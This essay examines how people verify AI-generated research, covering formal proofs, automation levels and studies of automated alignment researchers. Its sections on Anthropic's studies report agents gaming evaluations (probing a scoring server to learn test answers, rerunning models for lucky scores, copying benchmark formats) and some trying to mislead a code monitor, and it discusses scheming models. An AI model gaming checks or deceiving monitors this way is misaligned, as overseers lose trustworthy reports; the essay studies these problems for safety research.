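# Checking AI-generated research: how human verification works and where it turns into trust

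## What it means to check research, and what it means to trust it

A research result becomes useful to other people once they have some reason to accept it. In the sciences, colleagues read drafts, referees report on manuscripts, other groups repeat experiments, and readers accept a good deal based on the reputation of whoever did the work. These practices developed around human authors, who produce results slowly and usually understand what they submit.

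AI systems weaken both assumptions. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can run as an *agent* that receives a goal, uses tools such as a code interpreter or a literature search, and works for hours or weeks. An *automated researcher* is an agent, or a team of agents, that carries out research tasks with little human direction. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a statement of scope and an instruction to make progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, paper drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers estimated a full review would take months. Journals assume that an author has checked a manuscript before a referee reads it, but nobody had checked this material.

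What to do with such output matters most in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its largest branch is *alignment*, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. AI developers expect to hand much of this safety research to AI, and a mistake in it may be impossible to correct afterwards.

### Verification and trust

*Verification*, or checking, means establishing that work is right by inspecting it and the available evidence, without relying on the author's word. *Trust* means accepting work because of what one knows about who produced it or how. Most decisions to accept research involve both, in proportions that depend on the kind of work.

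Suppose a model gives a reviewer a mathematical proof, a codebase and a research proposal. The model wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The reviewer runs the checker, and it accepts the proof. The reviewer doesn't have to trust that the model was honest or careful, because the checker would have rejected a faulty step. But the reviewer still has to read the formal statement and confirm that it is the intended theorem. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) lists a case in which "odd" in the original became "prime" in the formal version, which still compiled.

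A reviewer of a thirty-thousand-line AI-generated codebase can run the tests, read the parts that look most consequential and try some inputs that might break it. These checks verify only part of the code. To accept the rest, the reviewer has to trust that the tests are good, and the model wrote the tests.

The proposal is for six months of work on a new way of detecting deception in AI models. The reviewer can follow the argument and may spot a gap in it, but can't test the central claim, because it concerns work that nobody has done yet. The case for it also relies on the model's reading of two hundred papers, most of which the reviewer has never opened. If the reviewer approves the proposal, that approval is based in large part on trust.

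Someone who sees only the three approvals cannot tell them apart because, as Gusev and Bernal Neira remark, a signature looks the same whether or not a review took place. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI system for literature reviews, similarly argues that the human checkpoints in such systems protect the work only if researchers use them to verify rather than to confirm. Participants rated how far they would trust the system's summaries without further human checking, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their answers varied widely, with an average of 3.02. These ratings are stated attitudes, and the study does not treat them as evidence that anyone would skip a check.

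### Judging the work and judging its source

A reviewer can gather evidence from the research itself (*output evaluation*) and from the system and procedure that produced it (*process evaluation*). Carlsmith (2025) draws this distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, using the example of a string theory textbook. A reader can assess the book's accuracy by reading it and trying to understand the claims, or by asking who the professors are and what peer review the book went through. A reader who knows no physics can attempt only the second and must rely on trust, though that trust may be well-founded.

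The two kinds of evidence also depend on each other. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective is assuming that Bob could not invent so much consistent detail. If Bob were vastly more intelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a code review procedure that reliably catches honest mistakes may miss a bug that an employee has hidden on purpose, so the value of a clean review depends on whether the employee would hide one.

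Evidence about process is easy to get for human colleagues. A researcher usually has good reason to think that a colleague is trying to get the right answer, so a fairly light reading of the colleague's paper may be enough. Carlsmith points out that such reasons are harder to get for an AI system. Reviewers who read an AI system's work only as closely as they would a colleague's will therefore learn less from the reading.

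The similar-sounding term *process supervision* refers to a training method in which people or models grade the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The graders are still reading what the model wrote. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites evidence that, in mathematics, process supervision can work better than grading only final answers.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and tasks people misjudge

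A proof is much easier to verify than a proposal, partly because of differences in length and difficulty, but more because a proof has clearer criteria for success. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp task* has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for a specified experiment are both crisp. A *fuzzy task* has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about what a paper's findings imply.

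A task can be fuzzy and still be easy to judge. People recognise pictures of buses almost perfectly, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph a picture of a bus. Problems arise with *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, in which human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves needed. These physicists were competent and largely agreed with one another, and a referee drawn from among them would have approved papers that assumed the aether. Adding more reviewers helps when their mistakes are unrelated, but not when they all err in the same direction.

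On these tasks, a reviewer's approval is no longer evidence that the work is correct, and training can make the problem worse. Developers train models partly by rewarding output that human judges rate highly. This reduces the mistakes judges notice but not the ones they overlook, so a larger share of the remaining errors are ones reviewers tend to miss.

Work that looks crisp can also depend on fuzzy judgement. In automated red teaming, one AI system searches for situations that make another misbehave, and the result may be a plain count of failures. But the searching system has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Checking the count doesn't check those choices. Evaluating research proposals depends most on fuzzy judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests how well models judge proposals for AI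 safety research, had no answer key, so it used the preferences of experienced researchers, who often disagreed with one another.

### Working context and scalable oversight

There can also be too much material for a person to read. The *working context* of a task is everything a model has read and produced while doing it, including papers, code, logs, notes and intermediate results. A reviewer normally sees only the end product. In September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents spent 88 hours proving that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. The report on the proof has 166 pages. Gusev and Bernal Neira put the agents' output at about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 760 years to read it all.

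The gap matters less for that result because the agents also wrote the proof in Lean, so a reader can skip the working and concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the claim. A reader would have no such shortcut for a research proposal from a run of the same size. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that even for ordinary manuscripts, referees cannot realistically reconstruct each AI-assisted analysis or identify every assumption behind a conclusion.

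*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces two meanings of *scalable oversight*, the field's name for attempts to extend human supervision. In a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, it meant making good use of limited human oversight when training a model. In a 2022 paper by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, it meant supervising AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The later sense has shaped most of the methods, which include having a second AI criticise the work, breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, and having two AIs argue before a human judge.

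Bodkin and colleagues think human attention will run out well before human ability does, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. They also found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of the later kind in production.

### Four levels of automated safety research

How much a person still checks depends on how much of the research the AI does. In *Automation collapse*, Irving, Korbak and Hilton (2024) set out four levels of automation for developing a method to train AI systems that are both highly capable and safe.

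At level one, people write the method and AI systems fill in details. For instance, language models might write a short explanation of what each neuron in another model responds to. People check the method as a whole, and they need a reason to be confident that no detail an AI supplies can make it unsafe.

At level two, an AI system explores and writes the methods. People judge each method by how the models trained with it behave in experiments that people designed or at least understand, without studying how the method itself works.

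At level three, people examine the results and also the AI's written account of the new method, including its mathematics, the design of any new experiments and the argument that the method is safe.

At level four, also called *deference*, people trust the AIs to know when they are right and no longer check the research. They can examine only the AIs themselves.

At level two, the AI can be inventive and people only have to read test results. *Automation collapse* mainly argues that these results alone cannot justify as much confidence as people would have in a carefully analysed human method. Suppose the AI's new method yields a model that passes every test. To gain that confidence, people could work out afterwards what the AI did and why it should be safe, but then they are checking the method itself, as at level three. Or they could have a good argument, made in advance, that the whole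 arrangement of AI researcher, research environment and tests would catch an unsafe model. In that case they have in effect written a safety method and left the details to an AI, which is level one. The arrangement then needs the same scrutiny as any other human design. For example, people would have to show that models cannot exploit consistent errors in human judgement.

Reading the AI's arguments avoids the collapse, but it is difficult. Suppose an automated researcher reports a scenario in which a new model behaves badly. It may have found the scenario by repeatedly rewording a harmless prompt until some unlikely phrasing produced the bad behavior. That would show that the model can be tricked, but it would be little evidence of whether the model has bad intentions. To tell the difference, a person has to understand in detail how the scenario came about and what would count as a realistic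 one. A commenter on the essay added that, even at level three, somebody needs a prior reason to think that a human's acceptance of such arguments is good evidence of safety, since the arguments may be unlike any that the human has judged before.

*Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), a news feature in Transformer, placed the AI assistance available at the time at level one. Its reporter asked alignment researchers how they would decide that a model was ready to do safety research independently, and they knew of no public benchmark and no agreement on what would be good enough. Meanwhile, companies have kept delegating work to AI. By August 2026, Anthropic described 26% of its research and development work as led by its own model, under human supervision.

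### Why safety research is the hard case

People have made wrong judgements in every science, and the sciences progressed anyway because later experiments exposed the errors. Physicists abandoned the aether, for example, after Michelson and Morley's measurements and Einstein's theory of relativity. A field can tolerate a good deal of mistaken approval if real-world results eventually reveal the mistakes without too much harm.

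Alignment research may not get that correction. In practice, it is used to produce an *overall safety assessment*, which combines many pieces of research to estimate how likely a new model is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues focus on whether the model is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The direct test would be to release a powerful model into situations where it could do great damage and see whether it does, but this could be catastrophic if the assessment was too optimistic.

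Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients directly tests what researchers want to know, but it may kill someone. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the results may mislead. Developers trying to make AI more capable have usable options along this range. If they want an AI that makes money, they can score it on a simulated trading account and then on a real one, and they can survive the trading losses and any failed training runs. But an error in the argument that a dangerous model is safe may leave nobody able to try again.

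Safety researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They run behavioural tests, look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and study small models that they have deliberately made to misbehave. Someone then has to decide how much those findings reveal about a more capable model in the real world, which is a fuzzy judgement that is hard to supervise. Combining the findings requires another such judgement. Ten papers may each suggest that a model is not scheming, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong for the same reason, and anyone who counts them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

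Leike (2026), who heads alignment research at Anthropic, is more optimistic. *Alignment is not solved* argues that researchers can already measure progress in several areas. One technique is automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the transcript. Leike also thinks people only need to build an automated researcher about as good as they are, whose work they can still read, and can then leave the alignment of superhuman systems to it. But Leike calls the auditing measure very imperfect, reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, and describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still understand what the models produce. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* likewise describes such audits as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

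Griffin thinks that whether automated alignment research can keep pace depends on finding tasks whose feedback is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. People who disagree about that may have different views on how much we can learn about superhuman models from experiments on today's models, and on whether capabilities will keep rising in small steps from one model to the next.

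## Proofs, code and measured results: work that can be checked without trusting its author

Some research results are easier to check than a safety assessment because they come with a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that may be very hard to find but that anyone can check easily by following a fixed procedure. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. The check works regardless of how the person who supplied the factors got them or whether that person is honest.

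If an AI system provides a certificate with its result, people can check the result no matter how inventive, or even dishonest, the system was in reaching it. In 2026, people came to accept some of the most surprising AI results in mathematics this way.

### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on the social network X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. According to Monash Lens' "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx", Alpöge had found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Fable 5.

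The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which take several numbers and compute several new ones by adding, subtracting and multiplying. Some of these maps have an inverse, a second map that recovers the inputs from the outputs. The Jacobian determinant is calculated from a map's rates of change at a point. If it isn't zero, different inputs close to that point give different outputs. The conjecture was that a polynomial map has an inverse whenever its determinant is the same non-zero number at every point.

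The mathematician Terence Tao wrote out the counterexample on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It turns three numbers x, y and z into three others:

- first output: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- second output: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- third output: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To confirm that the conjecture is false, a checker has to verify that two different inputs give the same output and that the determinant is constant. Checking the outputs takes only arithmetic. For the input (0, 0, −1/4), almost every term is zero and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Both inputs give the same output, so no inverse can exist.

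To find the determinant, the checker works out how fast each of the three outputs changes with each of the three inputs, arranges the nine results in a square grid and combines them by a standard formula. When x, y and z are all zero, this gives −2. The determinant might be different elsewhere, so the checker has to expand the whole formula. Every term that contains x, y or z cancels, leaving only −2. Computer algebra software does this almost at once, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code for it.

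Finding the map was much harder. According to the What's new post, the determinant could have contained terms of degree up to 18, so roughly 1,300 equations had to hold for all of them to vanish. The map consists of just three polynomials of degree seven in three variables, each with at most 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

None of this requires trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or the model. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the map in Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. Other people posted versions in Lean on the day of the announcement.

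A single counterexample refutes a claim about all maps, but examples that fit the claim can't prove it, however many there are. Nobody has yet proved or refuted the conjecture for maps of two variables. For some claims without a short certificate, a checker can still become almost certain by questioning the prover, an idea that later inspired AI debate.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Most theorems rest on long arguments that take a lot of work to check. Lean automates the checking. Someone first writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, defining any terms that its library lacks. A person or an AI then writes the proof, usually with the help of *tactics*, small programs that fill in routine steps. Lean expands the proof into a complete chain of elementary inferences and passes it to the *kernel*, a comparatively small program that checks each inference against a fixed set of logical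 rules. Bugs in the AI or the tactics don't undermine the result, because the kernel rejects faulty steps. If the kernel accepts the whole chain, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms.

Few fields have anything similar. Mathematicians disagree about which problems are interesting, but Tao (2026) notes in *Math 2.0*, the slides for a public lecture at Caltech, that they broadly agree on what counts as a correct and complete proof. Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, describes the assurance programs like Lean can give as ironclad. That is fair for the reasoning that leads from the axioms to the formal theorem, but people still have to check the axioms and the formal theorem themselves.

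At one end, the formal statement can differ from the intended one. The slip from "odd" to "prime" that Eigner and colleagues recorded is easy to spot once someone looks, but other slips are subtler. The Jacobian conjecture concerns number systems like the complex numbers, in which adding 1 to itself repeatedly never gives 0. Mathematicians also work with systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. There the map x − x² has the rate of change 1 − 2x, which equals 1 because 2 = 0, yet the map sends both 0 and 1 to 0. A formal version of the conjecture that didn't exclude such systems would be false for this trivial reason, and an AI could produce a fully checked disproof that had nothing to do with the real question.

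Lean's conventions can cause similar trouble. Its standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, and for non-negative whole numbers it defines 2 − 3 as zero. These choices are convenient and consistent, but a statement that looks familiar may mean something unexpected in a special case. A reader also has to check the definitions behind each term, because if a definition accidentally describes something that cannot exist, every theorem about it is true but uninformative.

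Even a faithful statement may be weaker than the headline. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem of September 2026 allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Two months later, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the equations break down without an outside force, which Tao described in a November blog post. Both results have computer-checkable proofs, but a reader who knew only that the checker had accepted them would miss this difference.

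Readers also need to check the axioms on which a finished proof depends, which Lean can list. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and a reader should be suspicious of any others, because the author of a proof can declare the hardest step to be an axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for steps that nobody has proved yet. A file that contains it still compiles with a warning, and the gap appears in the list of axioms. Readers still have to trust the kernel, but running the proof through a second, independent checker reduces how much. The Jacobian counterexample passed in two different systems.

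Stating the right thing to prove is just as hard for software. Suppose an AI proves that its sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list also meets that description, because the description doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. For a task like sorting, a user could instead check every output, since confirming that a list is in order and complete is easier than sorting it. Most software has neither a proof nor outputs that are so easy to check, only tests that each cover one case.

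### A proof that nine people read

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős thought that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane would grow only slightly faster than n. Anyone can count the pairs in a given arrangement, but no single arrangement can refute a claim about growth as n increases without limit. The disproof therefore had to cover infinitely many arrangements, and The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified it by reading it.

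Those nine people checked the work. Everyone else who accepts the result is partly trusting that they were competent, read carefully and would have reported a gap. This trust is ordinary and well founded, but a sceptic would find it harder to repeat the work of nine specialists than to repeat the Jacobian calculation, which takes an afternoon. Unlike a kernel, expert readers will probably notice if an argument proves something other than the advertised theorem, and they can explain the argument to others afterwards.

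Reading is slow, however, and AI systems often make it slower. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn describes many AI solutions as cryptic and poorly motivated, with elaborate calculations and needless complications. They may be correct and contain important new ideas, but reading one carefully can be awful, and mathematicians get little credit for it. Human authors can be just as hard to follow. Cohn argues that even if Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, in number theory, is valid, it has had less impact than it might have because other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully.

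### Research scored by a number

Machine learning experiments rarely produce proofs, but some produce a score for how well a method worked. If people choose the measure in advance and keep the test data away from the AI, they may be able to accept a good score without following how the AI came up with the method. Anthropic researchers have tried this twice on alignment problems.

In the first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on *weak-to-strong supervision*, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues had studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as an analogy for supervising future superhuman models. The weak model stands in for people, who will be able to judge such models only imperfectly.

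The score was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the weak teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the ceiling is 80%. If the strong model reaches 75% by learning from the teacher, it has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher.

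The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Wen and colleagues then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each started from a different, deliberately vague research direction, and they shared findings and code through a forum. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

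The agents never saw the correct answers to the test questions. They sent predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR, but they could do this as often as they liked, and each score contained a little information about the answers. An agent could change a single prediction, resubmit and learn the right answer to that question from whether the score rose or fell. Some agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Others trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score highest and built the next model on it. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was extreme, at around ten in hundreds of hours. They acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use to choose among methods, so the chosen method's score on it is inflated.

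Wen and colleagues ran a more independent test by applying two of the agents' methods from the chat task to judging mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting the methods' settings but not their design. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse. So leaked chat answers do not fully explain the best method's success, although the two methods differed greatly in how well they transferred.

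Transfer to a new task is stronger evidence than transfer to harder questions of the same kind. In earlier work on the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the weak teacher. On the code task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them. Each task also had a second test, which used questions from other sources for chat and mathematics and harder questions from the same source for code. Such tests often expose shortcuts, but shortcuts that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code data still passed, presumably because the new questions contained the same patterns. None of the researchers predicted these tricks. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the offending entries, so people were still inspecting the methods as well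 as the scores.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and trains the student on corrected labels. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report a PGR of 0.78 for it on the chat task, compared with 0.97 for the best method. The trial therefore shows little about how the best method would have done.

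### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) replaced this artificial problem with ten kinds of misbehaviour that a deployed model might plausibly show, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind. Each agent proposed a training method, used it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, received the scores and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

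Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. For example, a method that raised a model's result from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so excelling on two benchmarks could not make up for closing none of the gap on a third. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

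The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a stated goal, and was 82% for deception. As a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

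The comparison gave the agents two advantages. They saw their scores and revised their methods, while the human researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it. Each agent result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They say the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people then refine those methods. Agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

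Every failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents' instructions never mentioned and whose data the operating system prevented them from accessing. The top-scoring method beat the original model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced misbehaviour in Petri, an automated audit that runs over several turns of conversation. The gains are therefore hard to explain as memorised questions or tricks that suit one benchmark's format. Agents that optimised only one benchmark produced methods that did not generalise, so the variety of tests probably mattered.

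The held-out tests were narrow, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks that probe the same mechanism as the ones the agents were optimising. For example, a method that stops a model from lying under pressure might not stop it from lying when someone tells it to, and the deception test would not show this. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they checked for damage to only three abilities. Their benchmarks also could not measure failures that nobody had yet noticed. People did choose the benchmarks, but that safeguard is lost if a model defines its own measure of success.

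The agents had less room to cheat than in the first study. Before each training run, one AI monitor read the code and rejected forbidden data, and another compared the code with the agent's written description of its method. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same model hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor about a banned plan. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its failure. The true rate could be higher, since the same model that powered the agents also confirmed the cases of cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

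In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Because the agent was optimising its Petri scores directly, they are weaker evidence than in the main experiments, where Petri was an independent test of methods developed on other benchmarks.

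### Whether a correct answer is enough

Even a result that leaves no doubt can disappoint the people who wanted it. On 3 September 2026, days before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) warned in a Mastodon post that an AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Tao argued that the answer would matter little to weather forecasters, because the methods for simulating fluids are mature and their limits well understood. Two weeks after the proof appeared, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians said they weren't learning much from it.

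*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, argues that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because nobody could do it without developing new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies now produce solutions without the insight, often in a rush, and leave the rest of the process to others. Tao describes problem-solving as a proxy for the field's real goals that was accurate when proofs were scarce but no longer is now that they are abundant. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for new, well-motivated explanations, much as mathematicians have done for new proofs.

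The usual reply to calls for human understanding is that a correct answer is what matters. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (2026), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes this reply to a thought experiment from Tao's October lecture. Suppose an AI produces a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. How comfortable would people be taking it? Critics answered that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome it. On this view, insisting on human understanding is nostalgia or gatekeeping.

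Hullman thinks that defenders of understanding lose this argument if they treat understanding as a state of mind, separate from the result. The worry in the cancer example is that the AI passed the trial by exploiting a flaw in it. If the treatment then fails, someone must be able to explain what the claim rested on and respond to the challenge. Cohn makes the related point that people who lack understanding often ask for the wrong thing, so an answer alone is unlikely to be what they most need.

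The strength of the reply depends on what the check establishes. Three formulas and a page of arithmetic are enough for someone who only wants to know whether the Jacobian conjecture is true. By the next day, the What's new post also gave a geometric explanation. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. However, Tao had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step.

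A clinical trial and a benchmark score are weaker evidence than a proof, because a method can do well on them without doing what people wanted. The agents in the first Anthropic study found several ways to do well like this that its designers hadn't foreseen, and people caught them by looking at the methods. Wen and colleagues report that the agents' legitimate ideas were still understandable and took far less time to verify than to invent. They expect that if developers reward only outcomes, agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to keep their work legible. Chen and colleagues required their agents to write a short paper on each method before seeing its results, so that a person could work out what the agent had tried and why. The agents wrote 1,601 of these papers.

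## How well human experts judge research proposals and finished papers

Chen and colleagues could sort their agents' 1,601 papers by benchmark score before anyone read them. Research proposals have no such score, and many finished papers make claims that no one can verify with a single number, so reviewers have to rely on their own judgement. Several studies have measured how good that judgement is when experts read AI-written research without help from AI.

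### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

TASTE tests whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. To build it, Baig and colleagues first had to find out how consistently people judge them. They started with 93 proposals that safety researchers had pitched to participants in a four-month Anthropic fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and inferred a question that might have prompted it, such as why a model that resists attacks in testing still fails against new ones after release. The team removed questions that were vague or gave away the original idea, added some of their own, and ended up with 45.

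Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question, and a series of mostly automated filters cut these to three per question. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones, which the team thought raised quality but somewhat reduced novelty. The model then polished the remaining 135 proposals and shortened them to about 250 words each.

Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged the proposals. Four of them read the three proposals for each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical language model idea) to 5 (what a full-time safety researcher might propose) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. The four then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements for about 12 minutes per question, and each person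 then revised their own scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair. Those two had not heard that researcher's discussion, so partners persuading each other would not have raised the figure. Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After discussion, and counting only preferences held with strong confidence, they agreed 68% of the time.

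Across all confidence levels, agreement was slightly lower after discussion, at 49%. Among strongly confident preferences it rose from 59% to 68%, but those figures come from 70 and 58 comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance. When Baig and colleagues averaged the two partners' original scores instead of using the revised ones, agreement was only 57% rather than 68%, which is a further sign that discussion helped.

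They also recorded the discussions and had a model, Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. A short conversation can fix these problems, but it is less likely to resolve the two most common causes of disagreement. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, and in 21% they put different weights on importance, novelty and practicality. In one discussion, a researcher liked a proposal because it was a simple first step, and the other thought it lacked novelty for much the same reason. They agreed to disagree and barely changed their rankings.

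### What the filtering removes

Preferences that other experts share only half the time can't serve as a benchmark's answer key. Baig and colleagues therefore kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They allowed the two proposals to answer different questions, which made many more pairs possible. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs.

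For many of these pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals. To estimate agreement, the team drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label. The preferred proposal also got the higher score in 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on a more usual measure, which compares only researchers who scored both proposals, but that measure covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

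The 77% also depends on which pairs the limit removed. When the team removed pairs at random instead, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%. One researcher set 38 of the 92 labels and four of the ten set none, so the answer key depends heavily on a few people's taste, although a wider group checked it.

Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and none of the others scored above the range expected from guessing. Part of the shortfall arose because, when two proposals answered the same question, models paid too much attention to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 picked the preferred one 69% of the time.

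The 77% figure for people comes from a small and unusually clear set of choices. Of the 1,071 overall scores the researchers gave, 776 were a 2 or a 3, so most proposals looked about equally good. After discussion, the researchers expressed 353 preferences between proposals for the same question. They held only 65 of these with strong confidence, and only 19 of the 65 also had a two-point gap. For preferences held with weak or medium confidence, agreement after discussion was 46% and 42%, which is no better than guessing. A research group choosing its next project has to decide the close calls too. A proposal that one expert loves and another finds pointless may also be worth a closer look.

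### Why agreement is weak evidence of correctness

Disagreement between experts limits how accurate they can be on average. If one proposal in each pair really is better, then exactly one of two experts is right whenever they disagree. If they agree on 53% of pairs, their average accuracy is at most 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or 76.5%, and they reach that only if they are right every time they agree.

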